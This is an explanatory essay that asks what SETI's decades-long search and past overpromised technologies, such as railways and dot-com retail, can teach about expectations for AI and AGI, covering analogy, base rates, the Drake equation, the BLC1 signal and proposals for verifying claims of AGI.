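# AI expectations and earlier overpromised technologies: what SETI and past hype cycles can teach

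## What is being compared, and when does a comparison with the past count as evidence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as answering questions, writing programs or recognising a face. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. There is no settled boundary for what counts as AI, and no agreed definition of AGI or test for it. Several companies that build AI systems have still made AGI their goal, and their promises about it have led many people to look for past cases to compare it with.

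AI is often compared with the railways, the dot-com companies or its own earlier disappointments. A less obvious comparison is with SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. SETI researchers have looked for radio signals and other signs of technology beyond Earth for more than sixty years and have found none. The pursuit of AGI looks similar because it is also a long effort to reach a non-human intelligence, with the decisive result always expected in the future.

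Hype means public expectations of a technology that go beyond what the evidence of the time supports. An overpromise is a failed prediction about what a technology will do, or about when, how widely or how profitably it will do it. Observers can in principle recognise hype at the time, but they can identify an overpromise only afterwards. The two often occur together, though a careful forecast can still turn out wrong, and an unsupported one can come true by luck.

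At the end of 2026, the comparison between AI and past disappointments is so contested because the two most visible measures of AI have moved in opposite directions. Scores on tests of AI ability have risen fast, while shares tied to AI have fallen. The Nasdaq-100, a share index heavy in technology companies, ended November about 13 per cent below its October peak, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Whether people see promises coming true or a bubble deflating depends on which measure they watch, so they are largely arguing about different promises.

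### Four promises

A promise about a technology can concern what it will be able to do, when it will be ready, how widely people will use it, or how much investors will earn. A technology can fail on one of these and succeed on another.

The use of a technology spreads at its own pace. The historian David Edgerton points out in *The Shock of the Old* that steam power, the emblem of the industrial revolution, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, in both relative and absolute terms. Anyone who judged steam by how widely it was used in 1800 would have missed most of its later effects.

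The internet around 2000 shows how much the four can diverge. *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* (1999), a release from the market research firm Forrester, put US online retail sales at $20.2 billion for 1999 and at more than $184 billion for 2004. In Forrester's *The Web and Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion in Sales* (2000), the analyst Evie Black Dykema correctly said that dot-com retailers had "been dropping like flies all year" and that online retail was "alive and well". That same year, Forrester raised its forecast of sales for 2000 by 16 per cent, to $44.8 billion.

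Online sales reached the level forecast in 1999, but later than predicted. Forrester (2004) expected sales to more than double to $316 billion by 2010, which puts 2004 sales below $158 billion and at least $26 billion short of the 1999 forecast. APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester* later reported a five-year forecast that started from $334 billion, which is above the 1999 forecast. Forrester may not have counted the same goods each time, so these figures are more reliable for the order of events than for the size of the shortfall.

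The capability was there from the start and people did come to shop online, but the predicted timing was wrong, and many investors in online shops lost their money. It was a mistake to conclude from the bankruptcies of 2000 that the public would not shop online, and often also a mistake to buy shares in an online shop on the expectation that it would.

The same separation applies to AI. A fall in share prices is evidence about return. Prices drop when investors expect lower profits or higher borrowing costs, and neither has much to do with whether a system can write a working program. Use and return can also diverge. Around two-thirds of executive teams at major US companies discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most had given no specific evidence of productivity gains, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited in Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling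 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the longer run, a collapse in return could delay capability, because investors' money pays for the computers on which researchers build better systems, but anyone who relies on this causal claim has to argue for it.

### When does a likeness support a prediction?

Analogies for AI are easy to come up with. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…* (2023), lists 55 that people have offered, including a brain, the new electricity, nuclear weapons and a trick. The list also includes an alien, but not the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Maas worries that whoever picks one analogy tends to hide the fact that others were available, each with its own consequences for policy, though he does not object to analogies as such. The public has plenty of its own, and for *From tools to thieves* (2025), researchers asked more than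 12,000 Americans for theirs.

AI's novelty undermines a comparison with the past only if what is new affects the outcome being predicted. Some would reject all such comparisons because AI is new. The Windows on Theory blog post *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) argues that AI based on deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, is a fundamentally new concept, and that articles calling it "just like X" can mislead general readers. That is a fair warning against the word "just", but railways and computers were also new once, so novelty alone does not rule out comparison.

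The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) surveys philosophers' long-running work on this problem. An argument from analogy infers that a feature of a familiar case, the source, also belongs to a case in doubt, the target. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and rotate, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that living creatures inhabit them.

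John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities in such an argument its positive analogy and the known differences its negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet been able to check in the target. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set the features out in a table with one column for each case. The rows show where the two cases are alike, and the source column shows whether its features are related to one another. A good argument needs that relation as much as it needs the likeness. The similarities Reid listed were accurate, but little in his list explains why a planet should have inhabitants. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the properties that might matter.

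Hesse therefore required the link down the column to be causal. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential property of the source. In a later account, from 2010, Paul Bartha requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one, but it need not be causal. In mathematics, for example, it may be a proof. He also requires that the same connection could hold in the target, and a difference defeats the analogy only if the connection depends on the feature that differs. For predictions about technologies and markets, the connection will nearly always be causal, so the two tests are similar in practice.

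Counting the similarities between two cases is not enough to judge how well one supports a conclusion about the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life less likely, so early Mars is the better candidate for life despite being less similar to Antarctica.

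An analogy can give us reason to investigate even when we know of no cause behind it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. The fluid was also attracted to pointed metal. Franklin knew of no causal tie between this property and the other twelve, but the likeness gave him reason to test whether lightning shared it too, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Many comparisons between AI and the past are also strong enough to justify investigation but too weak to support a forecast.

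### Railways and AI, step by step

One argument holds that railways attracted huge investment and crashed, AI is attracting huge investment, and so AI will crash. Hackaday (2026), a technology site, made a version of this argument when it compared the data centre boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and wrote of "the inevitable crash". Hesse's table, filled in mostly from that article, looks like this.

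| Feature | British railways, 1840s | AI, 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush of money into physical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Known similarity |
| Politicians promote the schemes | Yes, with a chance to invest in them | Yes, as an economic boost and a strategic necessity | Known similarity |
| Life of what companies build | Some main lines still in use | Computers age quickly | Known difference |
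| Profits fall short of the promise | Yes | Open | Not yet comparable |
| Financial crisis from outside the industry | Bank of England gold reserve crisis, 1847 | Open | Not yet comparable |
| Crash | Yes | Predicted | The feature carried over |

It helps to define the conclusion first, because "AI will crash" might mean that share prices will collapse, that companies will fail, or that people will stop using the technology. The railway case is an argument about return on investment and does not support the last claim. Companies failed after 1847 and larger survivors bought them cheaply, but the trains kept running, and Hackaday remarks that only a fool would have predicted otherwise.

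The argument in the railway column goes straight from "huge investment" to "crash", without the premise that huge investment by itself causes a crash. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* says that "some additional premises are required" before shared properties support any particular further one. Hackaday's own history does not supply the missing premise. The article attributes the collapse to the gold reserve crisis, to new lines that failed to deliver the huge profits promised and, in some cases, to outright fraud. The scale of the investment determined how much people could lose, but the same sums would have ruined far fewer of them if the lines had been profitable.

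A repaired argument would run as follows. Railway investors paid for profits that the lines could not earn, and the companies failed when a financial crisis came. AI investors are paying for profits that AI services will not earn, and their companies could not survive a similar shock. So AI companies will fail in the same way. This version links the two cases by a shared cause of failure, and both claims about AI can be investigated. It is also no longer obvious, because investors disagree about whether revenue will ever cover the spending.

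Trains still run on some of the lines laid in the 1840s, whereas a building full of 2026 computers may have a short useful life. Hackaday argues that the analogy fails here. The difference does undermine one comforting conclusion, that a crash would leave behind something of lasting use. But it doesn't protect AI from a crash. If anything, it increases the risk, because equipment that ages fast has fewer years to earn back its cost.

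### Counting cases

Another way to fill the gap is to ask how often booms end in a crash. The past cases to which someone compares a new case are its reference class, and the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred is the base rate.

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, calculated such a rate for some forty national stock markets, using records from as early as 1900 up to 2014. In 72 cases a market had at least doubled within a single year. In the following year, three of the 72 lost half their value or more (Argentina, Austria and Poland), and six doubled again. After five years, about 15 per cent stood at less than half their level at the end of the boom, against about 6 per cent for markets in general, while 27 per cent had at least doubled again. A boom therefore more than doubled the risk of a crash at five years, but a crash was still the less common outcome. Although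 the one-year figure rests on only three crashes and the working paper had not been peer reviewed, its results fall far short of showing that a crash is "inevitable".

AI companies are not a national stock market, however, and the crash rate depends on which class of past booms we compare them with. Shares in one industry usually swing more than those of a whole country, so a class of industry booms should contain more crashes. A milder definition of "crash" would also raise the count. The Nasdaq-100's fall of about 13 per cent from its October peak would qualify if the threshold were 10 per cent, but Goetzmann required prices to halve. A class consisting of the South Sea Company in 1720, the railways and the dot-coms has a crash rate of 100 per cent, because people still talk about those booms on account of their crashes.

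That last mistake is survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that people remember because they succeeded or failed famously. A list of triumphs that experts once laughed at is no better a sample than a list of bubbles. Goetzmann included markets that wars and revolutions had closed, and counted them as near-total losses, because a sample of only the markets that still exist could have made booms look safer than they were. Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* that histories of technology have the same fault, since they follow the early years of inventions that later became important and leave out the majority. "Most inventions are never used; many innovations fail," he writes.

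The choice of comparison class can determine the conclusion in advance. Some economists group steam power, electricity and information technology together as "general-purpose technologies". Comparing AI with this group assumes it will succeed, because technologies get onto the list by succeeding, just as comparing it with inventions famous for being late assumes delay. Forecasters can avoid this by selecting cases by a feature observable before the outcome and counting every case that has it, as Goetzmann did when he included every market that doubled, whatever happened next. Where several reasonable classes give different rates, the forecast should cover a wide range.

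SETI cannot supply a rate because it is a single, unfinished search. A comparison with it has to pass Bartha's test instead. There must be some connection between how SETI researchers have worked and what has followed, and it must be possible for the same connection to hold for people building AI. One known difference is that SETI researchers can find only what already exists, while AI researchers are trying to make what they are looking for.

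## What did SETI promise, and what has it found?

The founders of SETI proposed a search and claimed little about its chances. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested in *Nature* that astronomers look for radio signals from other stars. They found the probability of success difficult to estimate, "but if we never search, the chance of success is zero". Wright (2021) explains in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that people had realised their own technology could both produce and detect signals across interstellar distances. This gave astronomers a reason to look, because they might be able to detect a civilisation no more advanced than ours.

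The radio astronomer Frank Drake carried out the first SETI search, Project Ozma, in 1960. He pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, and found no alien signal. Telescopes and computers have improved enormously since then. But astronomers have still not identified a technosignature, an observable sign of technology beyond Earth, as Prabu, DeBoer and colleagues (2026) note in *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures*.

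SETI researchers have searched for more than sixty years without a discovery. Whether that amounts to a broken promise depends on what they said would happen and how much of the search they have been able to carry out.

### Billions proposed, millions spent

In 1971 Bernard Oliver and John Billingham led Project Cyclops, a NASA study of what a thorough search would need. They proposed an array of radio dishes, each about 100 metres across, that NASA could expand over time to a thousand or more. They estimated that it would cost 6 to 10 billion dollars over 10 to 15 years, but NASA never built it. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (Long, 2019) quotes their warning that the search would "almost certainly take years, perhaps decades and possibly centuries".

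Members of Congress objected even to searches that cost a small fraction of that. Veggeberg reports in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* that SETI took about 0.1 per cent of NASA's $15 billion budget, or $15 million, and still came under attack almost every year. Congressional staff blamed the "giggle factor". A representative could easily get into the newspapers by linking the programme with little green men.

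NASA began a ten-year radio search in October 1992. At a budget hearing the following year, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada told Daniel Goldin, the head of NASA, that something in his budget "doesn't pass the smell test". KQED reports that Goldin knew few details of the programme and that the opposition caught him off guard. Bryan then introduced a last-minute amendment that ended the funding after about one year of observations. *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, in Scientific American, quotes his hope that this would be "the end of Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". The cancellation reflects what politicians thought of the search, so it is no evidence of what the search would have found.

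Private donors kept the field going. Oliver's money supported Project Phoenix at the SETI Institute in California, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for the Allen Telescope Array. In July 2015 the Breakthrough Prize Foundation committed $100 million over ten years to the Breakthrough Listen programme. In *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, MacMahon and Czech (2026) call it the most comprehensive search ever conducted. They work on the programme, but the claim is plausible. Breakthrough Listen's budget is only a sixtieth of the lowest Cyclops estimate, before adjusting for inflation.

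Public money for SETI returned slowly, and partly under a new name. In 2007 the astronomer Jill Tarter argued that SETI belonged with other searches for life, and coined the term "technosignatures". She modelled the word, which doesn't mention aliens, on "biosignatures", the signs of living things. Nielsen (2019), in *SETI's Charismatic Megafauna*, thought it conceivable that NASA would fund proposals about technosignatures but not any that mentioned SETI. Wright says the rebranding seems to have helped. In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter says that a NASA official, Alan Stern, rewrote a call for proposals to admit technosignatures, and that a Texas congressman, Lamar Smith, helped remove an explicit ban on SETI from the National Science Foundation's rules.

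The new name brought in very little money. Margot (2026) calculates in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that NASA awarded 11 technosignature grants from 1994 to 2024, worth $4.19 million in total, or about 0.0007 per cent of its funding over the period. Descriptions of SETI as a costly failure therefore overstate its cost. In 2022 NASA narrowed one of its programmes again, requiring applicants to show that their main aim was to advance the study of planets around other stars.

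### Predictions with a date

A few SETI researchers did say when they expected to succeed. In *Is Anyone Out There?*, his 1992 book with Dava Sobel, Drake described the detection of an alien signal as a discovery "which I fully expect to witness before the year 2000". He died in 2022 without witnessing it.

Congress cancelled NASA's search a year after Drake's book came out, but this only partly explains why his prediction failed. Project Phoenix continued the search with private money and also found nothing.

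Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute gave a later date. "I think we'll find E.T. within two dozen years," he told a symposium at Stanford in February 2014, meaning by 2038. He reasoned that astronomers had examined a few thousand star systems and would reach about a million in that time. They will probably reach a million sooner, because Breakthrough Listen adds about 29,000 previously unobserved stars a month at the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa, according to MacMahon and Czech. At that rate, a million takes less than three years, but nobody knows whether a million stars is enough to find extraterrestrial life.

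### The Drake equation

How many stars astronomers need to examine depends on how common civilisations are. The usual way to estimate that is the Drake equation, which gives N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect at any one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The ranges in this table come mainly from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

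| Factor | Meaning | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| R | Rate at which stars form in the galaxy | Fairly well measured, to within a factor of ten |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | Close to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per system that has planets | Estimates run from less than one in a trillion to more than 1, depending on what counts as habitable |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life appears | Almost unknown |
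| fi | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence develops | Published guesses run from 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect | Published guesses run from 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | From 50 to about 10 billion |

Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of civilisations that become detectable each year, and multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at once. If one appeared every century and each lasted 10,000 years, there would be 100 at any time.

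Astronomers can measure the first factors in the Drake equation but have to guess the rest. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty about the appearance of life at 200 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or more. Tarter has called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". It is useful for that, but people go wrong when they multiply their best guesses for each factor and treat the product as a forecast.

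Sandberg and colleagues use a made-up example to explain why. Suppose the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each factor is then 0.1, and multiplying nine of those together gives one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it contained none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Anyone who trusted that figure would be astonished to find the galaxy silent.

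But the calculation treats every factor as exactly 0.1, and nobody knew the true values. Sandberg and colleagues had a computer repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, and the galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of runs. The average was still 100 civilisations because a minority of runs produced hundreds or thousands, while many others produced almost none. If all nine factors are 0.05, half the best guess, the expected number drops from 100 to about 0.2, and the galaxy is probably empty. An average of 100 therefore gives little assurance that any civilisation exists.

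Sandberg and colleagues then did something similar with the real equation, for which published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. They took the values that different researchers had proposed for each factor and combined them at random into new estimates. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, yet about 30 per cent of the estimates fell below one. A reader who gave every expert equal weight would expect millions of civilisations on average, but should still allow roughly a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The 30 per cent summarises researchers' guesses and is no more reliable than they are. Even so, it removes most of the puzzle in the "Fermi paradox", the supposed conflict between a galaxy that ought to be full of civilisations and our failure to see any.

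### How much astronomers have searched

The silence would count for more if astronomers had searched most of the places where a signal might be. In 2010 Tarter and colleagues compared the search so far to checking the ocean for fish by dipping in one drinking glass. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) turned that comparison into a calculation in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* They described the search space as a "cosmic haystack" with nine dimensions, because astronomers can miss a signal in many ways.

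| Dimension | How a search can miss the signal | Range in the 2018 calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The signal is too faint | Transmitters of 10¹³ watts or more, roughly the strength of the former Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico |
| Position (three dimensions) | The telescope points elsewhere, or the sender is too far away | The whole sky, out to about 33,000 light-years |
| Frequency | The receiver covers other frequencies | 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz |
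| Bandwidth | The signal spreads over too many channels | Up to 20 megahertz wide |
| Repetition | Nobody is observing when the signal arrives | From continuous to once a year |
| Polarisation | The receiver picks up only some orientations of the waves | All orientations |
| Modulation | The software does not recognise the pattern | Steady signals only |

Wright and colleagues considered only steady signals, which reduced the nine dimensions to eight. They then calculated the fraction of this eight-dimensional volume that each large radio search had covered. Breakthrough Listen's survey of 692 stars covered 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the volume. All the searches together covered 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸, or six parts in a billion billion. The same fraction of Earth's oceans is about 8,000 litres, an amount between the capacities of a large hot tub and a small swimming pool.

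The exact fraction searched depends on the limits set for the haystack. Its volume grows with the fifth power of the distance limit, so doubling that limit would make it 32 times as large, and Wright and colleagues say they chose some of the other limits fairly arbitrarily. A review, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), calls its own version "a" haystack rather than "the" haystack, since there may be dimensions that nobody has thought of. Only an extraordinary change in the limits would make the searched portion comparable to an ocean rather than a hot tub.

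The calculation also assumes that the searchers' software detects every signal the telescope picks up. Margot tested this at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), by adding 10,000 artificial signals to real data. His own software found 94 per cent of them. When he simulated a method that many other searchers use, it found between 6 and 25 per cent of signals whose frequency drifts quickly, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating planet. Margot is comparing a rival method with his own, so an independent test would be useful, but some past searches probably covered less than the haystack figures imply.

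The pace of searching has picked up, but coverage remains tiny. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses the telescope's data while other astronomers use it for their own work, so the search needs no dedicated telescope time. It has made about 1.2 million usable observations since mid-2022. A new survey with the Allen Telescope Array will cover between 5.1 × 10⁻²¹ and 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ of the search space, according to *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026). That is at most about half a per cent of what earlier searches had covered by 2018.

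Searching from the ground is also becoming harder. Prabu and colleagues calculate that the share of a typical telescope's view with a satellite in it roughly doubled between 2008 and 2025. Satellites transmit narrow, drifting signals much like the ones SETI researchers hope to find. Breakthrough Listen's best-known candidate signal seemed to come from the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, but the team found that it was human interference.

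### What the silence rules out

In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson mocked exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, as a science that "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists". His remark still applies to SETI, and only a discovery would answer it completely. It is weaker as an objection to searching, because nobody could ever make a first discovery if they had to prove that something existed before looking for it. Wright quotes a petition in which Carl Sagan and 72 other scientists, including some who expected SETI to fail, argued that "the only significant test of the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence is an experimental one".

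A null result, in which a test finds nothing, still limits how common or how strong the thing it sought can be. Early limits are often so loose that they look silly. Wright and colleagues tell of a reviewer who read the first paper on neutrinos, tiny particles, from the sun. The detector was too weak to find the number that theory predicted, and the reviewer compared the work to standing on a mountain, reaching for the moon, and concluding that the moon was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues answer that this would have been real progress for people who knew nothing about the moon. Physicists later built better detectors and found the neutrinos. Wright and colleagues admit that SETI researchers have a harder task, because no theory predicts how many signals there should be or what form they would take.

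If a fraction f of stars had a detectable transmitter, the chance of examining n stars and finding no transmitter would be (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n. A search of n stars that finds nothing therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any fraction above about 3/n. Margot uses a more exact version of this calculation that allows for signals his software might miss. His team has recorded about 100 million candidate signals from more than 70,000 stars and attributes all of them to human technology. He concludes that fewer than one star in about 16,000 within 20,000 light-years has a transmitter that his search could detect.

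That limit applies only to transmitters that are more than 2,000 times as powerful as the Arecibo radar and transmit continuously towards Earth within one band of radio frequencies. It still allows about 60,000 such transmitters per billion stars.

Null results are more informative about civilisations that want us to notice them, and they are strong evidence that no such civilisation is nearby. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, argues that a nearby civilisation trying hard to make contact would aim a separate beam at each of the few hundred most Earth-like planets within about 650 light-years, rather than broadcast in all directions. With 60 megawatts per beam, the signal at Earth would be about ten billion times as strong as the faintest that SETI telescopes can detect, and astronomers with ordinary equipment would have seen it in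 surveys made for other reasons. The estimate of a few hundred targets comes from multiplying guesses, which Sandberg and colleagues warn about, and the rest of the argument depends on what aliens would choose to do. Zuckerman says that his limits do not cover civilisations that hide or have no interest in us.

The largest claims concern whole galaxies. Any civilisation that uses energy gives off waste heat, whether or not it wants to communicate. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains that a thorough search for this heat could show that very large alien energy supplies are absent, whereas a radio search that finds nothing has only failed to find one kind of message. In 2015 astronomers examined 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was capturing more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

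*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki, 2016) extended the search to galaxies that a civilisation had wrapped in artificial dust. These would glow faintly in microwaves, but Lacki found none in data from the Planck satellite, which covers about 3 million galaxies like ours. He concludes that societies able to harness a whole galaxy are so rare that they "basically do not exist" in the observable universe. People had seriously proposed such societies, so their apparent absence is a finding, and Simpson was wrong if he meant that a field without a discovery has nothing to report.

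Lacki goes further and infers that we are alone, or doomed, or both. This assumes that some civilisations would spread across their galaxies if they survived long enough. Without that assumption, the universe could contain many small societies that no search so far would have noticed, a possibility Lacki himself raises.

### Did SETI researchers overpromise?

At least one SETI researcher overpromised on timing. Drake forecast a discovery before 2000, and Shostak's forecast will be another overpromise if 2038 passes without a signal. Oliver and Billingham, who asked for the most public money, were far more careful. They wanted billions of dollars and told NASA that the search might take centuries. SETI researchers also broke no promises about adoption or financial return, because they had no product to spread and their donors did not expect a profit.

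The claim that SETI attracted some hype has better support. Sandberg and colleagues found that 64 per cent of published estimates put the number of civilisations in the galaxy above 100. Readers who took those estimates at face value would have thought it nearly certain that other civilisations exist, which the evidence never supported. In Congress, however, the search suffered more from ridicule than from inflated hopes.

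SETI is therefore a poor example of a technology that failed to deliver. Astronomers have covered a tiny part of the search space with little money, and the lack of a signal is no reason to expect AI companies to miss their targets. The mistake with the Drake equation is much more relevant to AI. Someone who estimates when AGI will arrive by multiplying best guesses for a series of uncertain steps will also get a single figure that looks far more certain than it is.

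## Can AGI be defined and verified the way SETI verifies a signal?

SETI's lack of a signal is a poor guide to AI's prospects, but SETI researchers have spent decades learning to tell real discoveries from false ones. AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik think people working on AGI should copy them. Their essay appeared in IEEE Spectrum in April 2025 as one of the three in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

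Begoli and Sadovnik argue that nobody studies AGI rigorously enough. They say companies such as OpenAI study its safety and social effects only as far as their leaders choose, and universities cannot afford a serious effort. They propose starting with a definition, as SETI researchers did when they decided to look for narrowband radio signals, which occupy a very small range of frequencies. AGI researchers would have to settle what "general" and "intelligence" mean, and whether a true AGI must be conscious.

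Begoli and Sadovnik think the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, is too weak to identify AGI now that chatbots converse so well. IQ tests could give a baseline, but psychologists wrote them for people, and a machine might do very well on one while failing much simpler tasks, so researchers would need new tests. When a SETI telescope picks up a promising signal, an expert group checks it against established criteria and at more than one observatory. Begoli and Sadovnik ask for internationally recognised protocols that would make verification of AGI similarly open.

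They admit that the analogy has limits. People would build AGI, whereas nobody controls whether aliens exist. AGI would also probably emerge slowly as engineers improved their systems, so detecting it could take years or even decades, while contact with aliens could happen suddenly. This concession is larger than they suggest, because astronomers check whether a particular event happened, and there may be no such event if AGI arrives gradually.

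### How astronomers ruled out BLC1

BLC1 best illustrates how SETI checks a signal. It came from the direction of Proxima Centauri, and the Breakthrough Listen team traced it to human interference. On 29 April 2019, astronomers were using the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to monitor the star for flares, and the team searched the same data for signs of technology.

Smith, Price and colleagues (2021), in *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, describe how they found BLC1. Over six days their software picked out 4,172,702 narrowband signals. To remove those from human technology, the astronomers pointed the telescope alternately at the star and at other objects. A signal from Proxima Centauri should appear only when the telescope faces the star, while one from a nearby transmitter usually appears wherever the telescope points. That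 left 5,160 signals, of which only BLC1 survived closer inspection.

BLC1 was less than 4 hertz wide, and no known natural source can produce a signal that narrow. Wright explains that natural radio sources are often clouds of gas, whose particles move at different speeds and so shift the frequency by different amounts. This always spreads the signal over a range of frequencies, so anything narrower has to be technological. BLC1's frequency also drifted slowly, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet. The signal lasted about five hours, with gaps, which is far longer than an aircraft or low satellite stays overhead.

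Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, then looked for an ordinary explanation for the signal. They confirmed that the telescope had worked normally and that Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. They also looked for fainter traces of BLC1 in the observations of other objects, and found only one doubtful signal, whose drift did not match BLC1's.

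Next they considered human transmitters in motion. No car or plane could have moved fast enough to cause the drift and still stayed in range long enough. The drift of a satellite's signal would have changed too quickly, and no space probe matched. An asteroid had passed within one degree of the star that day, so they calculated whether it could have reflected a transmission from Earth, but the drift did not fit. After these checks, BLC1 looked more mysterious than it had at the start.

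Researchers explained BLC1 by looking for similar signals. In the rest of that week's data and about 7,000 archived observations, they found five fainter signals at nearly the same frequency on other days. At least three of these also appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the target. The researchers then searched other frequencies at the time of BLC1 and found 36 signals with the same drift pattern and 27 with its mirror image. All of these also appeared off target, so they had to be interference.

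BLC1 and three of its lookalikes were separated by whole multiples of about 2 megahertz, the rate of a kind of clock used in digital electronics. When electronic equipment mixes two signals, it can create new ones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. Sheikh and colleagues concluded from this spacing that BLC1 was a product of such mixing. It had seemed to come from the star only because its strength happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's schedule. They observed the star again in November 2020 and in the spring of 2021, the second time on the same dates and at the same time of day as the original, and did not detect BLC1 again.

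The team concluded that the signal came from Earth without ever identifying the equipment responsible. They also turned their procedure into a ten-step checklist, because earlier SETI researchers had relied heavily on observing the target again.

BLC1 had passed the test that separates technology from nature. Separating alien technology from our own was harder, and the search method added to the difficulty. Picking the most convincing of four million signals tends to select whichever human signal looks most alien. Smith and colleagues accept this and say that any signal picked this way is probably an odd case of human interference.

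The researchers who ruled out BLC1 had the most to gain if it had been real. They published their data and software so that others could check their analysis. Even so, only one team did the analysis, using data from one telescope, and Sheikh and colleagues recommend that two observatories watch promising targets at the same time. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) notes that, under SETI's own protocols, researchers should validate a signal with other groups before they announce a detection.

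### The Rio scale

Checks like these can take years, but news of a signal may spread within hours. In 2000, in Rio de Janeiro, Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed the Rio scale to tell the public how excited to be about a signal while it is being checked. The scale saw little use and tended to rate signals too highly, so Forgan, Wright and colleagues revised it in *Rio 2.0* (2018).

The score R runs from 0 to 10 and is the product of two numbers:

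R = Q × δ

Q measures how much the signal would matter if it were genuine. A source gets more points if it is close, if we could communicate with it and if the senders know about us. The other number, δ, is the probability that the signal comes from an alien intelligence. It is the product of three probabilities: that something actually happened, that the instrument did not create it, and that it was neither natural nor human-made.

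Most signals have a tiny δ, so Forgan and colleagues use a questionnaire that converts probabilities to points. Ten points mean certainty, and every two points lost divide the probability by ten. Sheikh and colleagues answered the questions for BLC1 and got the minimum of 0 points, or a probability of 0.00001. Q was 7 because Proxima Centauri is close. Multiplying Q by δ gives 0.00007, and they reported a final score of 0.

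They object that a scale on which BLC1 gets zero cannot separate an intriguing signal from an obvious dud, and they suggest replacing it with a finer one. When Forgan and colleagues published their revision of the scale, no known signal scored above 1 on either version.

Forgan and colleagues also wanted astronomers to use the same term for each stage of checking. A signal is "speculative" when one group has analysed it using one instrument, and "unverified" when other groups have analysed the same data. It becomes "verified" once a separate instrument has measured it, and a "candidate" only when astronomers have also ruled out an instrumental fault. They call it a "discovery" only if they attribute it to aliens with high confidence. By these rules BLC1 never became a candidate, although the "C" in its name stands for that word.

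The useful idea for AI is to keep importance (Q) and credibility (δ) separate. A claim to have built AGI would get a very high Q whoever made it, which is a reason to pay attention to it but not to believe it. To estimate δ, someone would have to judge whether the test result was real, whether it was caused by the way the test was run, and whether something less than general intelligence could explain it. Nobody can judge the last without knowing what general intelligence is.

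### Defining AGI

SETI researchers never had to define intelligence. They looked for something observable that only technology is known to produce. Begoli and Sadovnik therefore ask AGI researchers to begin with a harder task than SETI researchers ever completed. The closest equivalent to a SETI signal would be a task that only a generally intelligent machine could do. Conversation once looked like a good choice, but chatbots now converse well, and people still disagree about whether these chatbots are generally intelligent.

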